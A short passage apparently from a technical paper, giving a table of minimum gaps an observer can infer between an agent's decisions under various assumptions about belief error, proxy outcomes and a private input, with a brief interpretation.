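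The table shows how these allowances add up in the favourable example, where 90% of patients already have Z = z and the two decisions succeed 90% and 20% of the time.

| What the observer assumes | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Exact grounding, utility on record | 0.53 |
| Recorded outcome only resembles the utility (α = 0.9, β = 0.1) | 0.38 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1, utility on record | 0.33 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1, and recorded outcome only resembles the utility | 0.20 |
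| Passive records of an agent with a private input, each decision taken half the time | −0.235 |

An observer who makes both allowances can still rule out the worse decision if the agent ignores differences of up to 0.1, but not if it ignores differences of 0.25. A private input widens the bounds more than both allowances together, even if the agent's beliefs are exactly right and its utility is recorded.
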